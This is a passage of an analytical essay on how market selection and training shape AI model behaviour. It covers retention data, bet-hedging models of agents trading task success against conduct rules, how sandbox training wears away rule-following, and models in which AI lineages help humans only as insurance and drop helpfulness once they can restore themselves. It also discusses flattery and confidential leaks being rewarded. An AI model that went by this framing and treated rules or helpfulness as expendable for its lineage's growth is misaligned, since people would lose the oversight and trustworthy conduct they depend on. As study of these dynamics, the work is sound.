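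Organisations can insist on qualities that individual users cannot check. *ML Compass* (Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing a model as a problem of getting the most value while keeping costs down and meeting minimum standards, such as a required level of safety. In its mathematical solution, some qualities sit exactly at the minimum because improving them further would cost more than it is worth to the buyer. A hospital that bought this way would exclude the least safe models but would not pay extra for one that was safer than required. However, the paper gives advice to buyers and does not record how hospitals or banks actually choose.

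Reliability at a task is also different from honesty or discretion. In Barres and colleagues' simulated offices, general capability was only weakly correlated with keeping confidences. Customers could reward working code and still do little to encourage traits they rarely observe.

The withdrawal of the April update partly supports the hopeful view, since OpenAI acted within days when user feedback and its own monitoring revealed a problem. But it had released the update because test users liked it. The behaviours users approve of in a short test can differ from those that earn their trust over months, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

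### Loyalty, defaults and downloads

Retention figures may not measure that kind of trust. *State of AI* found that about 40 percent of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. Later groups of new users were much less likely to stay. The report suggests that the first model to solve a difficult task keeps the people who needed it, because they build their systems around it. It found no similar group of lasting users for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick.

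People may also stay because leaving is expensive. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of caching, in which a provider stores text it has already processed and can charge less when a customer reuses it. The more a workflow relies on this stored text, the more its owner loses by switching providers, so switching costs can rise even while token prices fall. Some DeepSeek users stopped using its models and came back a few months later. Their return is better evidence of satisfaction than the continued use of people who never left, because they had already shown that they could leave.

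Developers on OpenRouter try new models quickly but move their work to them more slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that a new frontier version typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the platform. But when the available models change, models' shares take about five and a half weeks to move halfway to their new level. A poor model can therefore keep some of its traffic for a while, even among buyers who could easily switch.

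Launch offers complicate these records more than price cuts do. List prices changed in only 3.5 percent of the weeks that Zhang and colleagues observed for each paid version. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash both started at promotional prices that rose once many people were using them, and xAI gave away a model that then attracted many new users. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* notes that list prices can also differ from what customers pay, partly because of discounts for cached text.

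Marketing is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues compared versions from the same developer in the same quarter, which removes the effect of a brand's general reputation, and their estimate for capability changed by only 5 percent. But this comparison does not remove the effect of publicity for a particular release, so if companies promote their most capable models most heavily, some of the apparent reward for capability is due to advertising.

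In consumer products, defaults and retraining can outweigh every other influence on which model behaviour people get. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, millions of people changed models without choosing to. OpenAI had also released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. If ChatGPT gained users during that time, the totals would not show which behaviour had attracted them.

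Download counts avoid some of these problems, because a published file does not change. But they measure what developers download, which is a poor guide to what users like. A company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated test can download the same file every day. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models on Hugging Face, counts a derived model only if its stated parent is on the report's list and it has more than five downloads. It also leaves out copies that other people have repackaged to run on personal computers, so its count of derivatives misses part of the spread of open models.

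Downloads can easily mislead about what users want, as licences show. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that downloads have shifted from models with unrestricted licences towards models whose licences forbid certain uses. Laufer and colleagues found the opposite shift when developers adapt models, with derived models tending to have more permissive licences than their parents. Developers probably accept the restrictions to get the models they want, since the companies that make popular models have chosen restrictive licences.

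A trial with random assignment would separate these influences much better. A company could offer each person two fixed versions that differ in one behaviour, such as flattery, at the same price and with neither as the default, and record which version people were still using months later. OpenAI's A/B test of the April update was a partial version of this design, but it did not follow people long enough to see whether they would tire of the flattery.

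## Shared failures and dependence on human support

Sales, downloads and retention mostly reflect how a model does under ordinary conditions, and are a poor guide to rare events that hit every copy at once. Copies of a model share the same weights and often run in the same data centres, so a security flaw, a power cut or a court order can stop all of them on the same day. This kind of failure can end a lineage that has grown faster than its rivals for years.

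### Why the average misleads

Populations grow by multiplication, so a lineage that doubles in one period and quadruples in the next grows 8-fold, while one that triples twice grows 9-fold, even though both have an average growth factor of 3. Brennan and Lo (2011) use these numbers in *The Origin of Behavior* to explain why natural selection penalises risk. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of the growth factors, and a single growth factor of zero makes that mean zero.

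*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) models individuals that each choose once between two actions, reproduce and die. Offspring inherit only the probability *f* of choosing the first action. In one simulation, animals nest either in a valley, which floods when it rains, or on a plateau, which is too hot when the sun shines. The sun shines in 75 percent of generations, and animals in the right place have three offspring while the others have none. Ten animals that always chose the valley had 15.9 million descendants after thirteen generations, but it rained in the fourteenth and all of them died. The lineage that chose the valley 75 percent of the time had only 70,000 members at that point, but it had 174 million by generation 25.

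Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the model to AI agents whose task can conflict with a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might be asked for a confidential document and have to choose between sending it and withholding it. Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80 percent of generations and proper conduct in the other 20 percent, and the rewarded action is the same for every copy in a generation. Each copy that takes the rewarded action leaves two copies, and the rest leave none.

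A lineage that always takes the task action grows by an average factor of 1.6 per generation, or to about 12,000 descendants per founder after 20 generations. This average combines a 1.2 percent chance of a million descendants with a 98.8 percent chance of none.

If a share *f* of the copies takes the task action instead, the lineage grows by a factor of 2*f* when the environment rewards the task and 2(1 − *f*) when it rewards conduct. With *p* for the frequency of task rewards and *m* for the number of copies a successful copy leaves, the long-run growth rate is

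ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which means *f* = *p*. The fastest-growing lineage therefore splits its copies 80/20, which is called probability matching. An individual copy in this lineage earns a reward 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 percent for one that always does the task. Yet in a typical run of 20 generations, with 16 task rewards and 4 conduct rewards, the lineage grows 47-fold.

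Biologists call this bet-hedging. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines it as a strategy that raises geometric mean fitness while lowering the ordinary average. No copy has to understand the strategy, and the copies that take the less promising action gain nothing from it.

### The cost of the wrong split

Growth regret is the long-run growth that a lineage loses by splitting its copies differently from the best split. In this model it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

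regret = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

For a 90/10 split, this is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044 per generation.

| Task/conduct split | How often a copy earns a reward | Growth regret | Typical size after 100 generations, relative to the 80/20 lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 62% | 0.026 | 8% |
| 80/20 | 68% | 0 | 100% |
| 90/10 | 74% | 0.044 | 1% |
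| 99/1 | 79% | 0.429 | almost 0 |
| 100/0 | 80% | infinite | 0 |

Individual copies do better further down the table, but their lineage does worse below the 80/20 row. A small error in either direction does little harm, but doubling the error roughly quadruples the harm. The companion paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* uses the same measure to compare speeds of adaptation.

### Three ways to weigh a task against a rule

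Designers rarely know the reward frequencies in advance, so Brennan and colleagues compare three policies. A task-only policy, which always completes the task, grows fastest in a sandbox, a test environment whose automatic scorer checks only task completion. But it dies out the first time the outside world rewards conduct, so high scores in such a sandbox are no evidence that a lineage will last after release.

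A fixed-weight policy balances what is at stake on each side. If *u*_T measures the value of the task and *u*_C the importance of the rule, the probability of taking the task action is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*_T*u*_T − *θ*_C*u*_C))),

where the designer sets the weights *θ*_T and *θ*_C once. Some copies always take each action, so the lineage survives. But if *θ*_T is above zero, a valuable enough task outweighs any rule, including one that people never want broken.

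A learned policy keeps a count for each situation. If the environment has rewarded the task in *k* of *n* encounters, the share of copies that takes the task action is

(*α* + *k*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*),

where *α* and *β* represent the starting disposition. If both are 1, the lineage starts at one half and approaches the true reward frequency as it gains experience.

The paper compares the policies in 144 simulated situations, including 60 where people never reward the task. The task-only lineage lasts 1.6 generations on average. The best possible fixed weights give a regret of 0.074 per generation, while the learned policy's regret is 0.005 after 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation. The learned policy overtakes the fixed weights after about nine encounters per situation, so a designer with a good guess at the weights and little data would do better with fixed weights.

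The difference is clearest for an important rule (*u*_C = 2.5) that people never want broken. With the best fixed weights, 29 percent of copies break it when the task's value is 3, the highest value in the simulation, and 97 percent would break it at a value of 5. Under the learned policy, 0.7 percent break it at any value the lineage has met, because the count doesn't depend on the task's value. But in a new situation, the learned policy falls back on its starting disposition, which could be to break the rule half the time.

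The counting rule can also arise without a learner. Suppose a population contains many lineages, each with its own fixed split, and the initial splits follow the distribution that *α* and *β* describe. Selection then enlarges the lineages whose splits fit the rewards, and the population's average split changes exactly according to the formula.

### How later training wears away good conduct

Suppose an agent has met a situation *n*_H times among people who always rewarded the rule. Its developer then trains it in a sandbox that always rewards the task. After *n* sandbox encounters, the share of copies that breaks the rule is

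(*α* + *n*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*_H + *n*).

With *α* and *β* both 1, this share reaches one half when *n* equals *n*_H, so offsetting a hundred lessons takes a hundred contrary ones. Violations start much sooner. If an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy at each encounter, the median time to the first violation grows only as the square root of *n*_H.

| Earlier encounters that rewarded the rule | Sandbox encounters until half the copies break it | Median encounters until a checked copy breaks it |
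|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Checking 100 copies at each encounter instead of one cuts the last figure from 37 to 4. So a widely deployed model would probably break a rule somewhere long before its typical behaviour changed.

Forgetting makes the loss faster. If each new encounter moves the policy a tenth of the way towards the latest result, seven sandbox encounters are enough to reverse any amount of earlier experience. Brennan and colleagues found a similar contrast in small neural networks trained to predict which action would earn a reward. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rules 12 percent of the time after 21 sandbox encounters per situation, while networks that trained only on the newest example broke them more than 97 percent of the time after three or four. The paper proposes a test on language models but does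 not report one.

A developer could instead ban the task action in some situations, and in the model, later training cannot weaken the ban. But if people actually reward the task in 5 percent of encounters, the ban ends the lineage after 20 encounters on average. A ban is therefore safest where the developer is sure of the rule.

### Helping humans as insurance

In the cases discussed so far, people decide which action succeeds. Lo and Zhao apply the same mathematics to a different kind of dependence, in which people restore failed AI systems. They ask whether selection could then favour helping people, even if helping slows an AI lineage's growth in normal times.

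A shared failure occurs in each cycle of training and deployment with probability *q*. In a normal cycle, a self-directed copy spends all its earnings on replication and leaves *m* copies. A helpful copy spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people and leaves *m*(1 − *c*). After a shared failure, people restore helpful copies with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*. An accuracy *s* of 1 means they restore only helpful copies, and 0.5 means they do not distinguish between the two kinds. The parameter *a* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what human restoration provides.

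The share of helpful copies that maximises long-run growth is

*f** = *q*/*c* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with the cost of helping. The second is the protection a lineage gets without paying, either because people restore self-directed copies by mistake or because the lineage restores itself.

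Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of cycles and helping costs 10 percent of earnings. With perfect accuracy and no self-restoration, the best share of copies that help is 0.02/0.10, or 20 percent. Over 50 cycles with one failure, a lineage that never helps disappears. A lineage in which every copy helps survives, but one in which a fifth of copies help ends up 13 times as large because it avoids most of the cost of helping in the other 49 cycles.

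Setting *f** to zero gives the two thresholds. People must restore the right copies with an accuracy above

*s*_min = ((1 − *q*)*c*(1 + *a*) + *q*) / ((1 − *q*)*c* + 2*q*),

and the lineage's relative ability to restore itself must stay below

*h*_max = (2*s* − 1)*q*/((1 − *q*)*c*) − (1 − *s*).

In the numerical case, the minimum accuracy is 85.5 percent for a lineage that cannot restore itself. With perfect accuracy, the incentive disappears once self-restoration reaches 20.4 percent of human capacity. The table gives the best share of helpful copies for values in between.

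| Human accuracy | No self-restoration | 5% of human capacity | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% | 15.1% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helping people gives AI systems an advantage over self-directed rivals only if people favour the copies that helped. If the help makes people richer and better able to repair data centres, the rivals gain just as much without helping, so this general benefit creates no incentive to help.

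### How the incentive can disappear

AI lineages may become less dependent on people. If a lineage can spend its earnings either on helping or on its own backups, selection favours whichever provides more restoration for the same spending. In Lo and Zhao's model, the best share of helpful copies drops abruptly to zero once backups become slightly more productive.

Growth alone can have the same effect if people can restore only a fixed number of copies. Suppose self-restoration starts at 5 percent of human capacity per copy, human accuracy is perfect, and the AI population then quadruples. Human capacity per copy falls to a quarter of its earlier level, so self-restoration is now 20 percent of it, and the best helpful share falls from 15.1 to 0.4 percent. This argument applies to scarce resources such as replacement chips, but not to a software patch, which can repair a million copies as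 easily as one.

People may also stop choosing carefully. Evaluating AI systems takes effort, and people who make no effort may benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao divide people into careful ones, who favour helpful AI, and indiscriminate ones. If both groups benefit equally, the careful group grows more slowly and eventually disappears, and the AI systems then no longer have an incentive to help.

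Careful people can persist if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only when enough people are already careful. In the numerical case, if careful people are 95 percent accurate and the rest choose at random, at least 79 percent of people must be careful for selection to favour any helpfulness. An even larger share must be careful for the private benefit to outweigh the effort of evaluation.

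The model treats carefulness as an inherited trait, so its decline would take many human generations. Imitation could erode it much faster, as it did among the users in Bashir and colleagues' simulations. On the other hand, a regulator or insurer could pay for evaluation on everyone's behalf, which neither model includes.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The 80/20 result holds only if copies that take the wrong action leave no descendants and the same action is right for every copy. Brennan and colleagues relax each condition in turn. The table applies their formulas to an environment that rewards the task 80 percent of the time.

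| Change to the model | Best share taking the task action | Regret of an 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 |
| Copies that wrongly do the task keep 10% of their offspring | 89% | 0.017 |
| They keep 20% | 100% | 0.061 |
| Copies that wrongly refuse the task keep 50% of their offspring | 60% | 0.044 |
| The right action is common to all copies in half of generations | 88% | 0.021 |
| It is common to all in a tenth of generations | 97% | 0.103 |
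| It is never common to all | 100% | 0.163 |

Exact probability matching therefore fails under small changes. If rule-breakers keep a fifth of their offspring, the policy of always doing the task grows fastest instead of going extinct. Real penalties are often mild enough for this, since a provider can apologise, issue a fix and keep most of its customers. The case against bans also weakens, because if a wrong refusal removes only half of a copy's offspring and rule-breakers leave none, always refusing grows fastest whenever people reward the task in at most half of cases.

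Whether the same action is right for all copies depends on who judges them. A platform rule or a court decision applies to every copy at once. Individual users judge their own copies separately, so with many users the good and bad outcomes average out. A narrower conclusion still holds. If a shared event can eliminate every copy that took one action, the lineage needs some copies that took the other to survive it. The weakness of fixed weights also remains, because it depends on how the policy behaves, not on how copies reproduce.

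The insurance argument relies on copies of the same lineage making different choices. If all of them choose alike in each cycle, as copies with identical weights and instructions might, a lineage cannot have just a fifth of its copies help. Selection then favours always helping or never helping. In the numerical case, under Lo and Zhao's formulas, the minimum accuracy rises from 85.5 to 99.4 percent and the limit on self-restoration falls from 20.4 to 0.6 percent. The argument therefore barely holds for uniform deployments, where shared failures are most likely.

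For helping to bring an advantage, failures must also be close to total, because copies that survive a failure unaided have the same effect as self-restoration. If a quarter of all copies keep running, and human restoration would bring each failed copy back once, helping brings no advantage even with perfect accuracy.

It is also unclear whether human restoration works as the model requires. A company that restarts all its servers after an outage restores helpful and self-directed copies alike. This amounts to an accuracy of 50 percent and gives helpful copies no advantage. When people do choose which systems to restore, they may favour those they like over those that benefit them. The campaign to restore GPT-4o, for example, was partly about its personality.

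Restoration is not the only support people can give, however. If they also reward the copies they favour in normal cycles, adding a fraction *B* to a copy's usual earnings, selection favours helping all the time once

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*.

If buyers identify helpful systems with 95 percent accuracy and helping has a 10 percent cost, a bonus of about 11 percent is enough for selection to favor helping, no matter how rare failures are or how well the lineage can restore itself. Ordinary payments could therefore matter much more than rescue after a disaster, provided that buyers can tell which systems help them.

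Nobody has good estimates of how often failures on this scale occur. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, with no self-restoration and no bonus. Selection favoured some helpfulness in 7.9 percent of them. In 2.4 percent, it favoured enough to keep the human population from shrinking in the model as AI became abundant. With a bonus of 20 percent, that share rose to 36.4 percent. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of real outcomes.

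Selection of this kind may also be too slow to matter soon. In simulations that began with mostly helpful populations and then removed human controls, the median time to get close to the best share was 600 to 2,200 cycles. Even at three months per cycle, that is 150 to 550 years. Developers can retrain a model many times in a year, so over any shorter period their choices could easily outweigh the insurance effect.

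## How selection differs from gradient training

A developer can retrain a model within hours, while selection among products usually takes months or years. The two processes also differ in other ways, but a single step of either has the same mathematical form.

### One equation for both

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes any change in a list of parameters or average traits, *θ*, as

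Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*.

The force *f* is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric *M* determines how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The bias *b* covers systematic changes that do not come from the force, and *ξ* is random noise with mean zero.

For selection, Frank derives these parts from the Price equation. When a straight line is fitted to fitness as a function of a trait, the equation's selection term becomes the line's slope times the trait's variance. With several traits, the slopes form the Lande–Arnold gradient, and the metric is the traits' covariance matrix. The bias comes from changes in traits between parent and copy.

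Gradient descent fits the same form with a simpler metric, the learning rate, a single number that applies in every direction. The force is the gradient of performance, or the negative gradient of the loss.

| Part | Selection among variants | Gradient training of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Force | How relative fitness changes with each trait | How performance changes with each parameter |
| Metric | The variants' trait covariances | The learning rate, or an estimate of curvature |
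| Bias | Changes between parent and copy | Momentum from earlier steps, or a pull towards zero |
| Noise | Luck in which variants people copy | Random choice of training examples |

Suppose half of all users have a chatbot that flatters them 10 percent of the time, and the other half have one that flatters them 50 percent of the time. The mean rate is 0.30 and the variance is 0.04. If the chatbots' growth factors are 0.9 and 1.1 respectively, relative fitness rises by 0.2 as flattery rises by 0.4, a slope of 0.5. Selection therefore raises the mean by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, to 0.32. Counting users gives the same mean, because their shares become 45 and 55 percent.

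Now suppose a developer trains one chatbot whose flattery rate is 0.30 and treats that rate as a single adjustable parameter. If the training objective also has a slope of 0.5, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.04 moves the parameter by the same 0.02. But if both chatbots on the market flatter 30 percent of the time, the variance is zero, so selection changes nothing, while the gradient step is still 0.02.

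Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so the match does not mean the two processes will reach the same endpoint. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, also arrives at trait covariance as the metric, but argues that the noise matters too, because its relation to the metric determines which learning algorithm evolution resembles. Biologists have measured trait covariances extensively but have never measured the noise covariance directly.

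### The replicator equation as a learning rule

The replicator equation also follows a gradient, with the variants' shares as the parameters and mean fitness as the objective. The ordinary gradient treats a rise in share from 1 to 2 percent as being as large as a rise from 50 to 51 percent. The Fisher metric instead divides each squared change by the share, so the rise from 1 percent counts fifty times as much. The direction of steepest ascent under this metric is called the natural gradient. According to *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014), following the natural gradient gives exactly the replicator equation when fitnesses are constant.

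The choice of metric can change which products gain share. Chatbots A, B and C began with 60, 30 and 10 percent of users and growth rates of 0, 0.049 and 0.182. The ordinary gradient, adjusted to keep the total at 100 percent, compares each growth rate with the plain average, 0.077, so B would lose share from the start. The replicator equation compares each rate with the share-weighted average, 0.033, so B gains share at first.

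Computer scientists use a close relative of this equation, the multiplicative weights method, to choose among options whose payoffs they learn over time. The method multiplies each option's weight by e^(*ηf*ᵢ), where *f*ᵢ is the payoff and *η* the learning rate, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If *η* is 1 and *f*ᵢ is the logarithm of a variant's growth factor, this is the monthly rule, new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) compares the two methods and adds a learning rate to the step-by-step replicator equation. In a market, how strongly users respond to differences in quality has a similar effect to the learning rate.

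A single learner can follow the replicator equation too. In Cross learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action at random according to its current probabilities and receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1. It then moves the chosen action's probability a fraction *r* of the way towards 1 and shrinks the others in proportion. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that under certain conditions this process approaches the replicator equation as the steps become very small.

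Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, summarise the proof. If action *i* has probability *π*ᵢ, it gains *r*(1 − *π*ᵢ) when the agent chooses it and loses *rπ*ᵢ when the agent chooses something else. Averaging over all the choices gives

expected change in *π*ᵢ = *π*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

where *r*ᵢ is the action's average reward and *r̄* is the agent's average reward overall. Suppose an assistant flatters with probability 0.3 and earns 0.8 on average when it does and 0.6 when it does not. Its overall average is 0.66, so the probability of flattery rises by 0.3 × 0.14, or 0.042, per full-sized step.

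When Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with steps a thousandth of that size, the learners' paths closely followed the replicator equation in three different games. Other learning rules add terms to the equation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, adds an exploration term that acts like mutation. Börgers and Sarin found that when their conditions fail, the dynamics also include a tendency towards probability matching.

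The resemblance extends to language models. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe good and bad answers as competing types. If *p* is the probability of a bad answer, then

d*p*/d*t* = −*η*(*J*/*σ*)*p*²(1 − *p*)²,

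where *σ* is the spread of the scores. *J* is the fraction of good answers that the grader accepts minus the fraction of bad ones that it accepts.

If a grader accepts 90 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones, the difference, *J*, is 0.5, and training still drives out bad answers, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. If *J* is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the same reversal when they used deliberately corrupted scores to train a small Qwen model to write Python. A market would behave similarly if buyers kept whatever passed their own checks. Careless buyers would slow the spread of better products, but they would reverse it only if they accepted bad products more often than good ones.

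The squared terms in Rad and colleagues' equation have no counterpart in the replicator equation. They arise because ordinary gradient training adjusts the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. If a model mixes two policies, or ways of responding, in proportions *w* and 1 − *w*, gradient ascent on their scores multiplies the replicator equation's rate of change by 2*w*(1 − *w*). That factor is 0.5 for an even mix but 0.02 when one policy has 1 percent of the weight, so a rare but better policy spreads much more slowly than under the replicator equation.

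The starting mix also has a more lasting effect under gradient training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that when two policies earn the same top reward, ordinary gradient training keeps widening the lead of the more common one, whereas under the replicator equation the ratio between them stays constant.

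### When random changes climb the gradient

Selection can also approximate gradient descent on a model's own parameters. Suppose a parent with parameters *θ* competes with one copy that differs by a small random change *ε*, and the Fermi rule decides which of them survives. The difference in performance is roughly *ε* · ∇*F*, where ∇*F* is the gradient of performance. The altered copy therefore survives with probability

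½ + *β*(*ε* · ∇*F*)/4.

If changes in all directions are equally likely, the ½ contributes nothing on average. The average step is then (*βσ*²/4)∇*F*, where *σ*² is now the variance of the random change in each parameter. This is gradient ascent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/4.

This requires a fixed performance function, a fixed number of continuous parameters, tiny changes with no preferred direction, and a single line of descent with no mixing between variants. A version with many simultaneous changes works if variants exchange parts so freely that each change spreads or disappears according to its own effect on performance.

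Even under these conditions, selection matches stochastic gradient descent only in the average direction of change. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random batch of training examples. Suppose two parameters make no difference on average, but every example that pushes one up also pushes the other up. Training then moves them together, while symmetric random changes move them independently. Step sizes also differ, because a copy's probability of survival cannot exceed 1. Once performance differences are large, the step under selection therefore stops growing in proportion to the gradient.

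The comparison is fair if the claim is only that selection tends to climb a fixed measure of performance. A defender can argue that common training methods vary just as much. Adam, for example, rescales every step and adds momentum. A changing environment could also make the noise in selection correlated. But the comparison is too loose to predict speed or side effects, which are among the reasons engineers prefer one training method to another.

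Most of the conditions fail for deployed AI. System prompts are text rather than continuous numbers, developers make large and deliberate edits, and many variants compete at once.

### Selection uses up variation

In the two-chatbot market, selection starts at the same speed as gradient training but then slows down. The figures in the table apply if the chatbots' growth factors stay constant and the slope of the training objective stays at 0.5.

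| Period | Mean flattery under selection | Variance among users | Flattery under gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.0400 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.0396 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.453 | 0.0167 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.493 | 0.0028 | 0.70 |

Selection cannot raise the mean flattery rate above 50 percent, the rate of the more flattering chatbot. Likewise, if every chatbot on the market flattered 40 to 50 percent of the time, users who disliked flattery could not bring the average below 40 percent by switching.

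New releases restore variation, but not necessarily in the direction users want. Engineers can design evolutionary algorithms to preserve variation. CMA-ES, Frank's example, tests random variations around its current best guess and keeps enough of them to continue searching. An AI market has no such safeguard, so an unpopular model can be worth preserving for traits that buyers may later want.

Gradient training doesn't need variation among models, but reinforcement learning needs variation in a model's outputs. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training on a question has nothing to reinforce if the model never answers it correctly.

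Barzdukas and colleagues showed how closely training can resemble selection. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on transcripts from two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice correctly answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from their labels. The model initially answered as each character about half the time, but after reinforcement learning on the A questions, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions.

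The model still had the capability to answer B questions, but the character that used it had been outcompeted. The experiment shows that a developer can lose a useful behaviour through competition inside one model, just as a market can lose one when buyers abandon the only product that has it. It can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training works this way, because the researchers built this model to fail.

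### Twenty variants, nineteen directions

Selection can also change traits only in certain combinations. In a market with 20 fixed variants, the shares must add up to 1, so only 19 can change independently. The averages of all the variants' traits can therefore move in at most 19 independent directions, even if each variant has billions of parameters. A gradient, by contrast, has a component for every parameter.

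Suppose one chatbot flatters 10 percent of the time and takes four seconds to reply, while another flatters 50 percent of the time and takes one second. Users who switch between them can reduce average flattery only by increasing the average wait, by 0.3 seconds for every 4-point fall. Training might reduce both flattery and waiting time, if that is technically possible. Users who want several improvements at once therefore depend on developers to offer a product that combines them.

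The limit does not hold over time if somebody keeps producing new variants. In evolution strategies, an engineer adds random noise to a model's parameters to create a population, scores each variant once, and moves the original model towards the variants that did well:

*θ* ← *θ* + *α*(1/*N*)∑*Z*ₙ*ε*ₙ.

Here *N* is the number of variants, *ε*ₙ the noise in variant *n*, *Z*ₙ its score relative to the others and *α* the learning rate. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every parameter in models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 variants per round. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 31.2 to 66.8 percent. The best reinforcement learning method they tried reached 55.1 percent.

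Each round could move the model in at most 29 directions, because the relative scores add up to zero. But every round used new random directions, so over several rounds the model could move in more than 29. The method may not work for every stage of training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch this way needs large populations.

These experiments favour selection more than a market does. The engineer generates new variants every round, tests them all on the same problems and combines what works. A market mostly copies whole products, and new ones arrive when companies decide to release them.

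### Credit for whole variants

Backpropagation computes a neural network's gradients, which estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Training can then adjust the parameters that contributed to a mistake and leave others almost unchanged. A customer who switches chatbots makes a single choice that reflects accuracy, tone, price and speed together. This is why the arithmetic agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market could lose accuracy when only their token use affected their survival.

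Under selection, an unwanted trait can survive as long as no competitor offers the same advantages without it. If the best coding agent also leaks confidential information, buyers may keep choosing it until a similar agent that doesn't leak becomes available. A developer who notices the leaks, however, can train against them directly.

The contrast is weaker for reinforcement learning, which often gives one score to a whole answer. Qiu and colleagues note that assigning credit to individual words is difficult and possibly unhelpful. But a developer can score millions of answers from the same model, so features that make no difference to the score tend to average out. A market may have only a few dozen important variants, so two unrelated traits can easily stay linked by chance.

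### Outcomes instead of a stated loss

A developer writes down a training objective and can inspect or change it, but selection in a market has no written objective. Anything that leads people to keep or copy a system adds to its fitness, including an advertising campaign or a rival's outage.

Selection can favour qualities that a training objective omits, such as a pleasant interface or responsive phone support, but it acts only on outcomes that actually occur. Suppose ten companies adopt an agent that saves money but has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disastrous leak at each company. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of them has a leak in the first year, in which case other companies would see only the savings. In training, a developer could simulate thousands of dangerous situations and penalise the agent each time it caused a leak.

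*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats reinforcement learning as selection among patterns of computation inside a model. Reward makes some patterns more influential, but developers also run separate tests and may change or reject a model that fails them. A pattern can therefore earn high reward and still have no influence after release. The training objective is a good starting point for predicting a model's behaviour, but the tests that decide which version is released also matter.

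### Moving targets

Gradient training without noise does not make performance worse if the objective is fixed and the steps are small enough. Selection can make performance worse when success depends on what others are using, as the spread of grabbing agents showed. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) points out that the replicator equation in its general form does not always follow a gradient, so there may be no single quantity that selection increases across the whole population.

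Each side in a contest may still be improving its own payoff as fast as it can. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) proves that under replicator dynamics, each player follows the steepest ascent of its own payoff, using the same metric as before. Suppose banks' agents can watch one of two payment routes, and fraudsters' agents can use either. The banks want to choose the same route as the fraudsters, who want to avoid a match. Bloembergen and colleagues show that in this game, Matching Pennies, the population shares circle around the even split. Both sides therefore keep adapting without making lasting progress.

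A negotiating or security agent that has displaced all its recent rivals may still lose to an older one. Buyers would need to test it against a fixed set of opponents, including some that are no longer common. Training can have the same problem when models learn by playing against one another or when users change in response to a model, because the objective is then no longer fixed.

### Months and hours

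The median frontier version loses half its revenue share in twelve weeks. Training can change a model much faster than that, even when the training uses feedback from real customers. The code editor company Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its Tab model and collect data for the next training step, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. At two hours per cycle, the model could change about a thousand times in twelve weeks.

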